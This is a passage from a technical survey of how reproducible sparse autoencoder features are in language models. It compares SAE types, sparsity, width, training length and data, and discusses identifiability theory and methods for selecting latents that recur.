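Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and HierarchicalTopK. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens have more active latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. A HierarchicalTopK SAE learns one dictionary that has to work at several values of k.

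| SAE type | Active latents per token | Unstable | Stable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 0.833 |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.6% | 76.4% | 0.856 |
| TopK | 32 | 5.3% | 61.9% | 0.862 |
| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 0.892 |
| TopK | 80 | 11.8% | 49.9% | 0.902 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 9.7% | 52.3% | 0.892 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 2.8% | 71.6% | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 0.884 |
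| JumpReLU | 93 | 3.8% | 60.2% | 0.902 |

Raising k improves a TopK SAE's reconstruction but makes its latents less reproducible. ReLU SAEs have hardly any unstable latents, but they explain less of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

However, poorer reconstruction can't fully explain the ReLU SAEs' stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, yet it has about a ninth as many unstable latents. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explains exactly as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80, and has a third as many unstable latents. Some of the ReLU SAEs' shortfall in explained variance may also come from shrinkage, which doesn't change the direction of any latent.

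A large k can reduce stability much more than the table shows. *Neighbor Crowding* swept k on Pythia 70M, using SAEs with 8,192 latents and three seeds. The share of latents with a match in both of the other SAEs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents never activated, even though the loss included a term meant to revive them. Dead latents explain only part of the drop, because just 16% of the live ones were stable. The layer has 512 units, so k = 256 allows one active latent for every two units, which barely enforces sparsity. The average live latent would be active on about one token in ten.

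There is less evidence on whether features survive. In a set of small GPT-2 SAEs with 12,288 latents, two TopK SAEs trained on web text with different seeds share about 55% of their latents. A TopK and a BatchTopK SAE share 54%, so changing between these types reduces the overlap about as much as changing the seed. But when trained on simple children's stories, a TopK and a BatchTopK SAE share only 43%. TopK SAEs with k = 16 and k = 64 share 43% on web text and 33% on the stories. These figures come from very few SAEs, but they suggest that many latents depend on the chosen sparsity.

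### Conflicting rankings of TopK and ReLU

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained seven types of SAE on 500 million tokens and scored them by MCC, the average cosine under one-to-one matching. The table shows five of the types, and the other two scored between Gated and ReLU SAEs on both models.

| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
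| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

In a Gated SAE, a gate decides whether a latent is on, and a separate calculation sets its value.

Using an average cosine instead of the share of latents above 0.7 probably didn't reverse the order by itself. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under a curve of the share of latents above each threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied their threshold, ReLU SAEs stayed ahead of TopK SAEs throughout, so an average over the same SAEs would probably favour ReLU too. Paulo and Belrose also found that average cosines and shared fractions followed the same trends when they varied k, width and training time in TopK SAEs. It seems more likely that the two groups' SAEs themselves differ.

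Dead latents are the most likely reason for the difference. A dead latent stays near its random starting direction, so it matches other dictionaries only at chance level, but it counts toward the MCC as much as any other latent. Song and colleagues found many dead latents in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia and few in the TopK and Gated ones. If 45% of a dictionary is dead, with an average cosine of 0.1, and the rest averages 0.8, the MCC is 0.485. That is close to the ReLU score on Pythia, even though the live latents in this example agree about as well as those of a TopK SAE. The Gated SAEs fit this explanation. They also train with an L1 penalty, but they have few dead latents and score nearly as well as TopK.

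At most 0.6% of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead, unless the count excluded dead latents. Their training set-up includes a loss term that revives dead latents. Ghosh and colleagues, who used the same training library as Song and colleagues, list such a term for BatchTopK SAEs but not for ReLU ones. If Song and colleagues did the same, their ranking partly reflects which SAEs were trained with this term.

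Rare latents lower the average too, though less sharply. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia, latents active on at most 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. The rarest group had only 127 latents, so it barely affects the TopK score. ReLU SAEs have a larger group of rare, inconsistent latents.

The two studies also chose their settings differently. For each type, Song and colleagues tried six sparsity levels and reported the one with the highest MCC, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared types at similar sparsity. On Pythia, Song and colleagues' best TopK setting was k = 20, the smallest value they tried, which fits the other evidence that a small k helps. Their ReLU SAEs may have been much less sparse than their TopK ones. In Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Gemma, an L1 penalty of 0.012 left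 about 1,290 latents active per token, and a penalty of 0.015 left 914. Song and colleagues' best ReLU setting on Gemma had a penalty of 0.03, so it was presumably sparser, but it may still have had many more active latents than the 80 of their best TopK setting.

Training length is a weaker explanation, because ReLU SAEs seem, if anything, to stabilize sooner than BatchTopK SAEs. When Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million, 47% of ReLU latents matched, but only 29% of BatchTopK latents did. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens, however, and ReLU SAEs might need more than 500 million to stabilize.

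Delisle and Tan tested the L1 penalty by adding it to the loss of a TopK SAE on GPT-2. The share of the 50 most important latents that matched across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents fell only from 64 to 63.5, and reconstruction outside the dominant direction was almost unchanged.

In the earlier example, rebuilding (12, 0, 0) from two slanted latents takes values that add up to 20, while a single latent pointing along the axis takes only 12. An L1 penalty therefore favours the single latent, whereas TopK favours neither solution. With the penalty, however, the number of slanted latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and the share of them that matched across seeds rose from 3% to 72%.

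Ordinary ReLU SAEs shared 95–100% of their top 50 latents in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested, including both that Song and colleagues used. TopK SAEs shared 9% on Pythia 160M. These results cover only 50 latents per dictionary, so they can't be used to rank whole dictionaries. Still, an L1 penalty probably makes live latents more reproducible at a given sparsity, and Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs probably scored higher because they had fewer dead latents. Checking this would require computing both scores on the same SAEs at matched sparsity, with dead latents counted separately.

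### Width

Paulo and Belrose found that seeds agree less as dictionaries get wider. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for TopK SAEs are more mixed. The table compares dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents:

| Model and layer | Unstable, narrow | Unstable, wide | Stable, narrow | Stable, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
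| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |

The wider dictionary is more stable in layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia, but usually somewhat less stable in the later layers. Layer matters more than width in GPT-2, where the unstable share of the narrow dictionary falls sevenfold between layers 4 and 10. The jump to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia looks like a training problem, because nothing similar happens in layers 4 and 10, but the published figures aren't enough to establish the cause.

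Wider dictionaries may also need more training. With k = 64 and a billion tokens, the average latent is active 3.9 million times in a dictionary of 16,384, but fewer than a million times in one of 65,536. Liu varied both width and training length on layer 21 of Pythia 410M, with the number of latents ranging from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary). With enough training, agreement reached a similar level relative to chance at all widths. Only with less training did there seem to be a width beyond which agreement broke down.

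Leask and colleagues studied whether latents survive when a dictionary grows. A general latent in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE, as in the earlier example of legal text. Simple matching could then count the general latent as lost or the narrower ones as new features.

Their method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the small SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0), a squared error of 4. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 2) reduces the error to zero, so this latent carries information that the small SAE lacked. Adding one that contributes (3, 0) instead changes the reconstruction to (6, 0) and raises the error to 13. That latent duplicates information the small SAE already has, so it can help only if it replaces its counterpart there.

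Leask and colleagues found both kinds in larger SAEs, and call them novel latents and reconstruction latents. The novel latents show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. But the latents in larger dictionaries may not be basic units. When they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If wider dictionaries keep adding information while combining ideas that a narrower one would keep apart, no single width gives the right list of features.

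Many latents survive widening. In the small GPT-2 SAEs trained on web text, 89% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 have a match in a dictionary of 12,288. Two dictionaries of 3,072 that differ only in seed share 83% of their latents. A latent from the small dictionary is therefore at least as likely to survive a fourfold widening as a change of seed. Only 26% of the larger dictionary's latents have a match in the smaller one, about what one would expect from the difference in size.

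### Training length

Reconstruction converges long before dictionaries trained from different seeds agree. In Liu's small network trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that decoder directions agree before the latents' activations and functional effects do. If training stops when the decoders match, the latents may therefore still behave differently.

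Longer training can also make latents much more stable in language models. In the Pythia 70M sweep, the stable share of latents labelled either stable or unstable rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion. At k = 256, though, stability stayed near zero throughout, so longer training did not make up for a poor choice of sparsity.

More training doesn't remove all instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main TopK SAE on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. The unstable share's drop from 9.8% at a billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion is no bigger than the discrepancy noted earlier between their two figures for the billion-token setting, so the plateau may begin well before 10 billion tokens.

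Ghosh and colleagues measured feature survival by comparing SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B. A latent has the "same partner" if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both pair it with the same latent in the longer-trained SAE. A strict match also requires both the encoder and decoder cosine similarities to exceed 0.7.

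| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Ghosh and colleagues take the high "same partner" rates as a sign that recognisable counterparts appear early, but shared starting weights could also explain them. In two of the three example pairs printed, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. One of these pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, and its explanations describe the word "average" in one SAE and mathematical formatting in the other. These two latents may have become partners mainly because they started from the same weights.

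It is also unclear whether the amount of data or the amount of training made the difference. Ghosh and colleagues say that the number of training steps was fixed, but also that the SAEs used each selected activation only once, in batches of 2,048. That would give the 5-million-token SAE about 2,400 steps and the reference SAE about 244,000.

### Training data

Most studies that compare SAEs across random seeds train them all on the same text. Song and colleagues list changes in data and domain among the sources of variation they did not test.

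The small GPT-2 SAEs offer a rough ranking. With TopK SAEs of 12,288 latents on layer 8, a change of seed leaves 55% of latents in common when the training text is OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 56% when it is TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. So agreement between seeds is about the same on two very different kinds of text. A change of dataset leaves far fewer latents in common:

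| Training data compared | Shared latents |
|---|---|
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

The Pile and RedPajama are both large, varied collections of text, and the SAEs trained on them used the same seed, which should have helped them match. But they shared only about half as many latents as two SAEs that differed only in seed. Data therefore mattered more than the seed or the changes in sparsity and SAE type described above. The comparison covers one layer of one small model, with about one pair of SAEs per row, so the ranking of these factors is more reliable than the exact percentages.

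This order makes sense because when only the seed changes, the best possible dictionary stays the same and the SAEs differ in how they approach it, but new data can change the best dictionary. For example, a latent for legal citations would not help an SAE reconstruct activations from children's stories. The SAEs trained on one dataset still reconstructed activations from other datasets fairly well, which suggests that different sets of latents can capture much of the same information.

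Which activations are selected from a dataset also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation furthest from those already chosen. In Gemma, farthest-point sampling selected more unusually large activations, which raised the average activation length by 29% in the 5-million-token sample. The resulting SAEs got better explanation scores in 79% of comparisons but reconstructed activations less accurately. These benchmark scores don't measure how many individual latents survive the change in sampling.

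### Combinations that no one has swept

Most of these studies vary one or two choices and hold the others at a single value:

| Study | Choices varied together | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | type and sparsity | one layer of GPT-2, one width |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | model, layer and width | TopK only |
| *Neighbor Crowding* | k and training length | one layer of Pythia 70M, one width |
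| Song and colleagues | type, sparsity and model | one training length, one width per model |
| Delisle and Tan | type and model | 50 most important latents |
| Ghosh and colleagues | type, width, model and amount of data | matches to a longer run, not to other seeds |
| Liu | width and training length | average similarity, not individual latents |

None of these studies varies SAE type, width and training length together while measuring agreement between seeds across the whole dictionary. The advantage of ReLU over TopK might therefore shrink or grow in wider dictionaries, or after training on 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues' 8% plateau comes from one SAE type, one width and one value of k, and could be much lower for JumpReLU or for a smaller k.

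The largest gap is that no study here trains many seeds on each of several datasets and follows individual latents across both. In the 96-seed experiment, 52% of latents were stable, but every SAE was trained on the same web text. We don't know how many of those latents would also survive a change of dataset, and the low matches between datasets suggest that it could be well under half of the dictionary. Training many seeds on each dataset would also separate latents that depend on the text from latents that vary between seeds anyway, which a single SAE per dataset can't do.

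## Why sparse autoencoders settle on different features

If two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features, either training did not reach the best dictionary or there is more than one best dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues separate these possibilities in a theorem about SAEs trained on different amounts of data. The dictionaries converge if four conditions hold: the SAEs have the same loss function, each sample is large enough to represent the whole distribution, training reaches the lowest possible loss, and all dictionaries with that loss contain the same features. The last condition, called identifiability, means that only one dictionary fits the data best, apart from changes in the order and scale of its latents.

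SAEs that differ only in their seed have the same loss, and training on up to 10 billion tokens did not remove the unstable latents in GPT-2. That leaves the last two conditions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, because the loss is nonconvex and has many local minima where training can stop. But the loss would be nonconvex even if the data identified a unique set of features, because reordering the latents of a best dictionary gives another equally good minimum.

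### How sparse data can determine a dictionary

Suppose every activation mixes two features from a fixed set. Mixtures of features 1 and 2 fill one plane, and mixtures of features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. An SAE that uses two latents per activation, and has no more latents than there are features, must place a latent on that line to reconstruct both planes. If feature 1 only appears with feature 2, there is just one plane, which doesn't determine the direction of feature 1 within it.

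Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version for any number k of active features. The dictionary A that generated the data must meet the *spark condition*: for any two lists of feature values f and f′ with at most k nonzero entries,

Af = Af′ implies f = f′

So no activation has two different explanations that each use at most k features. Equivalently, every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Three directions in one plane break this rule for k = 2. If the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) could be 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third.

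Now write the data as X = AF, where each column of F lists the feature values for one activation. Suppose a second dictionary A′ of the same size also reconstructs X exactly, using values F′ with at most k nonzero entries per column. If the data cover enough combinations of features, then

A′ = APD and F′ = D⁻¹PᵀF

where P only reorders the features and D only rescales them. The second dictionary therefore contains the same features as the first. Song and colleagues adapt this theorem to SAEs. Their version asks both dictionaries to meet the spark condition, but Hillar and Sommer need it only for the one that generated the data.

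Covering enough combinations takes a lot of data. With 16 features and k = 3, there are 560 combinations, and the theorem uses 3 × 560² = 940,800 activations. If the activations are random, Hillar and Sommer show that about 44,800 are enough for a 95% chance of a unique solution. An SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64 has more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, so no text collection could cover them. These numbers of activations are sufficient but may not be necessary, as Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning often succeeds in computer experiments with less data than their bounds require.

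### What a TopK SAE would have to satisfy

Song and colleagues focus on TopK SAEs because the theorem needs a fixed limit on the number of active features. The table lists what must hold before it guarantees that two such SAEs have the same features:

| Condition | Status on a real language model |
|---|---|
| At most k latents are active on each input | true by design |
| Reconstruction error is almost zero | measurable, but the main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues miss about 11% of the variance |
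| If the decoder turns k-sparse values f into an activation, the encoder recovers f | researchers can test this on samples |
| The data contain the required combinations of features | researchers cannot check this, because they don't know the true features |

The third condition guarantees the spark condition. If two lists of values, f and f′, gave the same activation, the encoder's single output for that activation would have to equal both, so f and f′ must be the same.

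The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which no SAE on a language model achieves. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to noisy data in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016). They show that with noise, the recovered dictionary is unique only up to an error that depends on the noise, and that some of the original features can still be recovered when the spark condition fails or when the researcher overestimates the dictionary's size.

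None of these results guarantees that training will find the best dictionary. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language models as empirical evidence of consistency and do not claim that the theorem applies.

### Tests with known features

To test the theory, Song and colleagues generated 50,000 data points from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They trained SAEs with 16 latents and compared the learned features with the true directions, using the average absolute cosine similarity under one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, scored 0.63.

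A score of 0.63 is close to chance, since 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score slightly over 0.6. The standard SAEs had reached 0.72 earlier in training, so they seem to have found some of the structure and then lost it.

The comparison may also be unfair to the standard SAE. The true features took both positive and negative values, but a ReLU latent can only be positive or zero. Representing one such feature would take two latents pointing in opposite directions, so 16 latents would be too few. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps the sign of each value. If their TopK SAEs did the same, this difference could account for much of the gap.

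Next, they made the dictionary larger or smaller than the true set of features, with eight features active at a time. In the table, recovery is the match with the true features, and agreement is the match between SAEs with different seeds. The chance levels are approximate and assume 20 dimensions, as in Song and colleagues' closely related tests.

| True features | Latents | Recovery | Chance | Agreement | Chance |
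|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The oversized SAEs found the true features well but agreed less with one another. Song and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates, since several latents may match one true feature well and different runs end up with different ones. But if every SAE had two close copies of each feature, they would still agree, so the spare latents must vary between runs. For example, if the 80 best latents agreed at 0.90 and the other 80 at 0.64, the average would be 0.77.

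The undersized SAEs did much worse than their scores suggest, with recovery only about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score and agreement about 15% of the way. This case may be the most relevant to language models, which probably have more features than any SAE has latents. But chance agreement is far lower in a real model, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the TopK score of 0.82 on Pythia 160M is much stronger evidence of shared features than the 0.75 here.

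Another test varied k. With 40 true features in eight dimensions and eight features active at a time, recovery was best when k was also eight. It fell sharply for smaller values of k and more gently for larger ones. The theorem can't explain this result because its spark condition would require sets of 16 independent directions, and eight dimensions allow only eight.

Real features also differ in frequency. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups of 80 and made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. Each SAE had only 80 latents. The number of latents representing a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34, so common groups got more than their proportional share. The most common group appears in 34% of the data and, by this formula, gets about 36 latents, while the rarest appears in 3.4% and gets fewer than two.

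In a larger simulation with 400,000 features, latents that activated more often also matched better across seeds. This relationship was weak in SAEs with 80 or 160 latents and strong in SAEs with 10,000. In the smaller SAEs, even many fairly common features get no latent of their own. A rare feature can therefore be real and still fail to recur across seeds because the dictionary is too small.

### One subspace, many sets of axes

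A feature could also fail to recur because SAEs find the right region of activation space but divide it differently. Take a plane, and suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another has latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). They reconstruct the activation (1, 2) as

1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1)

2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8)

Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents. The latent values add up to 3 in both cases, so even an L1 penalty wouldn't favour either dictionary on this input. If all the activations in the plane were like this one, the data would determine the plane but not the axes.

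Each latent here still has a cosine of 0.8 with its counterpart, which is above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Larger subspaces allow much worse matches. In r dimensions, a direction can have a cosine of only 1/√r with every axis, which is 0.1 for r = 100. Two SAEs could then share a subspace without any matching latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents arise in this way. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. The latents for the first 80 reappeared under nearly every seed, but those for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The spark condition fails for these 20 because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The SAEs still recovered the other 80, as Garfinkle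 and Hillar's result allows.

SAEs trained with different seeds probably differ in more than their choice of axes within the plane. If one SAE placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, they would match over 99% of the directions in it. Since the reappearance rate is only 25%, many of these latents probably point partly out of the plane, in ways that depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the subspaces learned under different seeds were clearly more similar than chance, which is compatible with latents pointing partly out of the plane.

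The data also contained some information that the SAEs had missed about the individual features in the plane. The researchers took activations on which only one unstable latent was active, subtracted what the other latents contributed, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's latents were. However, the method required knowing in advance that there were 20 such features, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstructions.

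In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of stable and unstable latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which each group's directions spread. With groups of equal size, it was about 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions (roughly 500) for unstable latents and 81% (roughly 620) for stable ones. The unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller region, but it still has far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

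They then checked whether this region recurs across seeds. The main directions of one seed's unstable latents captured another seed's unstable latents almost as well as that seed's own main directions did. But a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would already capture about 65% of the squared length of directions in that space. A second test gives better evidence. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE, then applied it to SAEs with other seeds. It scored about 0.67 to 0.73 on F1, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, and it did almost equally well on new seeds. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling all latents unstable would score only 0.18.

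Unstable latents tend to occupy a particular part of activation space. It is less certain whether SAEs merely choose different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results support one possible mechanism but do not show that it produces every unstable latent.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Both accounts so far assume that a feature is a direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts instead form *manifolds*, smooth curves or surfaces in activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests that the model also uses the positions between the days.

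An SAE could represent a loop in several ways. Suppose the loop is a circle centred on zero and the SAE has three latents to cover it, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. It can reconstruct any point on the circle from the two nearest latents, and so can an SAE with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. If activations are equally common all around the circle, neither set of latents is better, yet the nearest latents in the two sets have a cosine of only 0.5. The feature is the whole circle, so neither set is more correct than the other.

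Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two main ways of representing a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole manifold. In *tiling*, different latents respond to different regions of it. They also describe an intermediate state called *dilution*, in which many overlapping latents together represent the manifold.

In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best at about k = 4, and larger k led to dilution. Five types of SAE trained on Llama needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

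These results show that SAEs divide continuous concepts into pieces, and the geometry explains how the pieces could differ between seeds. But the main experiments compare types of SAE and sparsity levels, not seeds, so they do not measure how much of the instability arises this way. In GPT-2, the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found mostly responded to spelling patterns, such as words beginning with "Tro". These may not lie on a smooth curve as dates, colours and temperatures do. Manifolds are therefore a plausible cause of some instability, but perhaps not of most of it in that experiment.

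### Is there a true set of features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Their results strongly support the claim that no single SAE of this kind can be complete, because some latents with clear meanings appeared in only one of their nine SAEs.

A complete list of features could still exist. Different SAEs could each recover a different part of a large true set, as Song and colleagues' undersized SAEs tended to do. Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs seem to "diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale", because the share of matching latents falls in wider dictionaries. But the number of matching latents can still rise. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable share barely changed when the dictionary was made four times as wide, so the number of stable latents rose from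 about 7,300 to 28,300.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is the newest argument that a true set of features exists. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of "atomic" features and proves a uniqueness theorem. If the atomic features appear in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

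They also prove that an SAE too small to hold every feature can still recover the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all features outside the m most common. An SAE with m latents and a suitable k, trained to nearly the lowest possible loss, recovers every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. A feature must therefore be common compared with all the features that don't fit. If pᵢ falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of m, so an SAE needs four times as many latents to double it. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

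The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should also appear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the figure was at most 15%.

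These results show that SAEs of different widths, or trained on different datasets, learn some of the same directions. They are weaker evidence that these directions are atoms, because someone who regards SAEs as merely useful decompositions could also expect nearly every SAE to find some especially useful directions.

The theory also makes a sharper prediction, that general features which split into narrower ones as SAEs grow will return once the SAEs are large enough. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for a latent that detects words beginning with "a". But their largest SAEs also had more active latents per input (a higher k), and the smaller SAEs no longer lost the general feature when they had the same k. The splitting may therefore have come from too small a k, which the theory allows, so the example doesn't show that greater width brought the feature back.

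The theory also implies that common features should be the most reproducible. This was true in the embedding models, but in Pythia 70M frequency only weakly predicted stability.

Song and colleagues argue that SAEs can achieve high consistency and that researchers should report it whenever they compare or share SAEs. Their scores of about 0.8 for TopK SAEs, along with the high stability of ReLU SAEs in other studies, support the first claim. But consistency alone doesn't establish that a feature is real. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees the same tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. If two features nearly always occur together, SAEs trained with every seed might similarly merge them into one latent, which would recur perfectly.

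Consistency between SAEs can also come from the loss function. The L1 penalty that Delisle and Tan added to a TopK SAE raised agreement partly by favouring one of several equally accurate reconstructions. That makes the result reproducible, but the choice may not reflect anything in the language model itself. In the test with 160 latents for 80 features, each SAE recovered the true features well even though the SAEs agreed only moderately with one another. Song and colleagues say that consistency doesn't replace tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

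Gerasimov and colleagues look for shared structure at a higher level than single latents. Their classifier results are good evidence that unstable latents are not pure noise, and that SAEs with different seeds have something in common even where their latents fail to match. However, a region of about 500 dimensions is too large to name or inspect as one feature, and broad regions are easier to match than single directions. Someone who finds an unstable latent for words beginning with "Tro" can reasonably suspect that GPT-2 represents spelling in that part of activation space, but whether it has a separate feature for "Tro" remains open.

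## Selecting and training for features that recur

Researchers who know which latents recur can build a dictionary from them, look for signs that identify such latents without retraining, or change the training so that more latents recur. All three can make SAEs agree more, but agreement alone doesn't show that the features belong to the network, because giving every SAE the same fixed dictionary would produce perfect agreement.

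### Pooling latents from several SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from TopK SAEs they had trained with different seeds. They went through the latents one at a time and added each decoder direction to a pool, unless the pool already held one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They then estimated how often each direction reappeared among the source SAEs, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent directions, and trained it on about 2 million tokens.

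The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as the originals and had far fewer unstable latents. An SAE initialized from the least frequent directions reconstructed worse than one trained from random weights for the same number of tokens, so the brief training was not enough to make every starting dictionary reconstruct well.

On standard benchmarks, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher than an ordinary one for explanations (0.850 against 0.818) and for detecting a concept from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656). It scored slightly lower on two tests in which researchers remove latents to change how a classifier behaves (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

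A modest number of source SAEs is enough, though small pools give only rough estimates of how likely a latent is to reappear. With four SAEs, a latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three of the others. Pooling also discards latents that only one SAE found, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, even if they are meaningful.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried weighting errors more heavily in the loss along directions where activations vary little. This reduced instability but made explained variance much worse. Pooling avoided that trade-off, but they caution that a single training run might not be able to avoid it.

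### Predicting recurrence from one SAE

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a cheaper approach. A classifier learns to separate stable from unstable latents using six statistics from a single SAE:

- how often the latent is active
- its average value when active
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it on those tokens
- the length of its encoder vector
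- its encoder bias, the constant added before the sparsity rule
- neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its direction and the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary

The usual metric for such a classifier is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Suppose three stable latents get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unstable ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The stable latent scores higher in five of the six stable-unstable pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

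The 87% and 61% given earlier for Pythia 70M are AUROCs of 0.869 for all six statistics and 0.610 for activation frequency alone. Neighbour crowding alone reached 0.816. These scores exclude latents that matched in only one of the two comparison SAEs, which are probably the hardest to classify, so the classifier would be less accurate on a whole dictionary.

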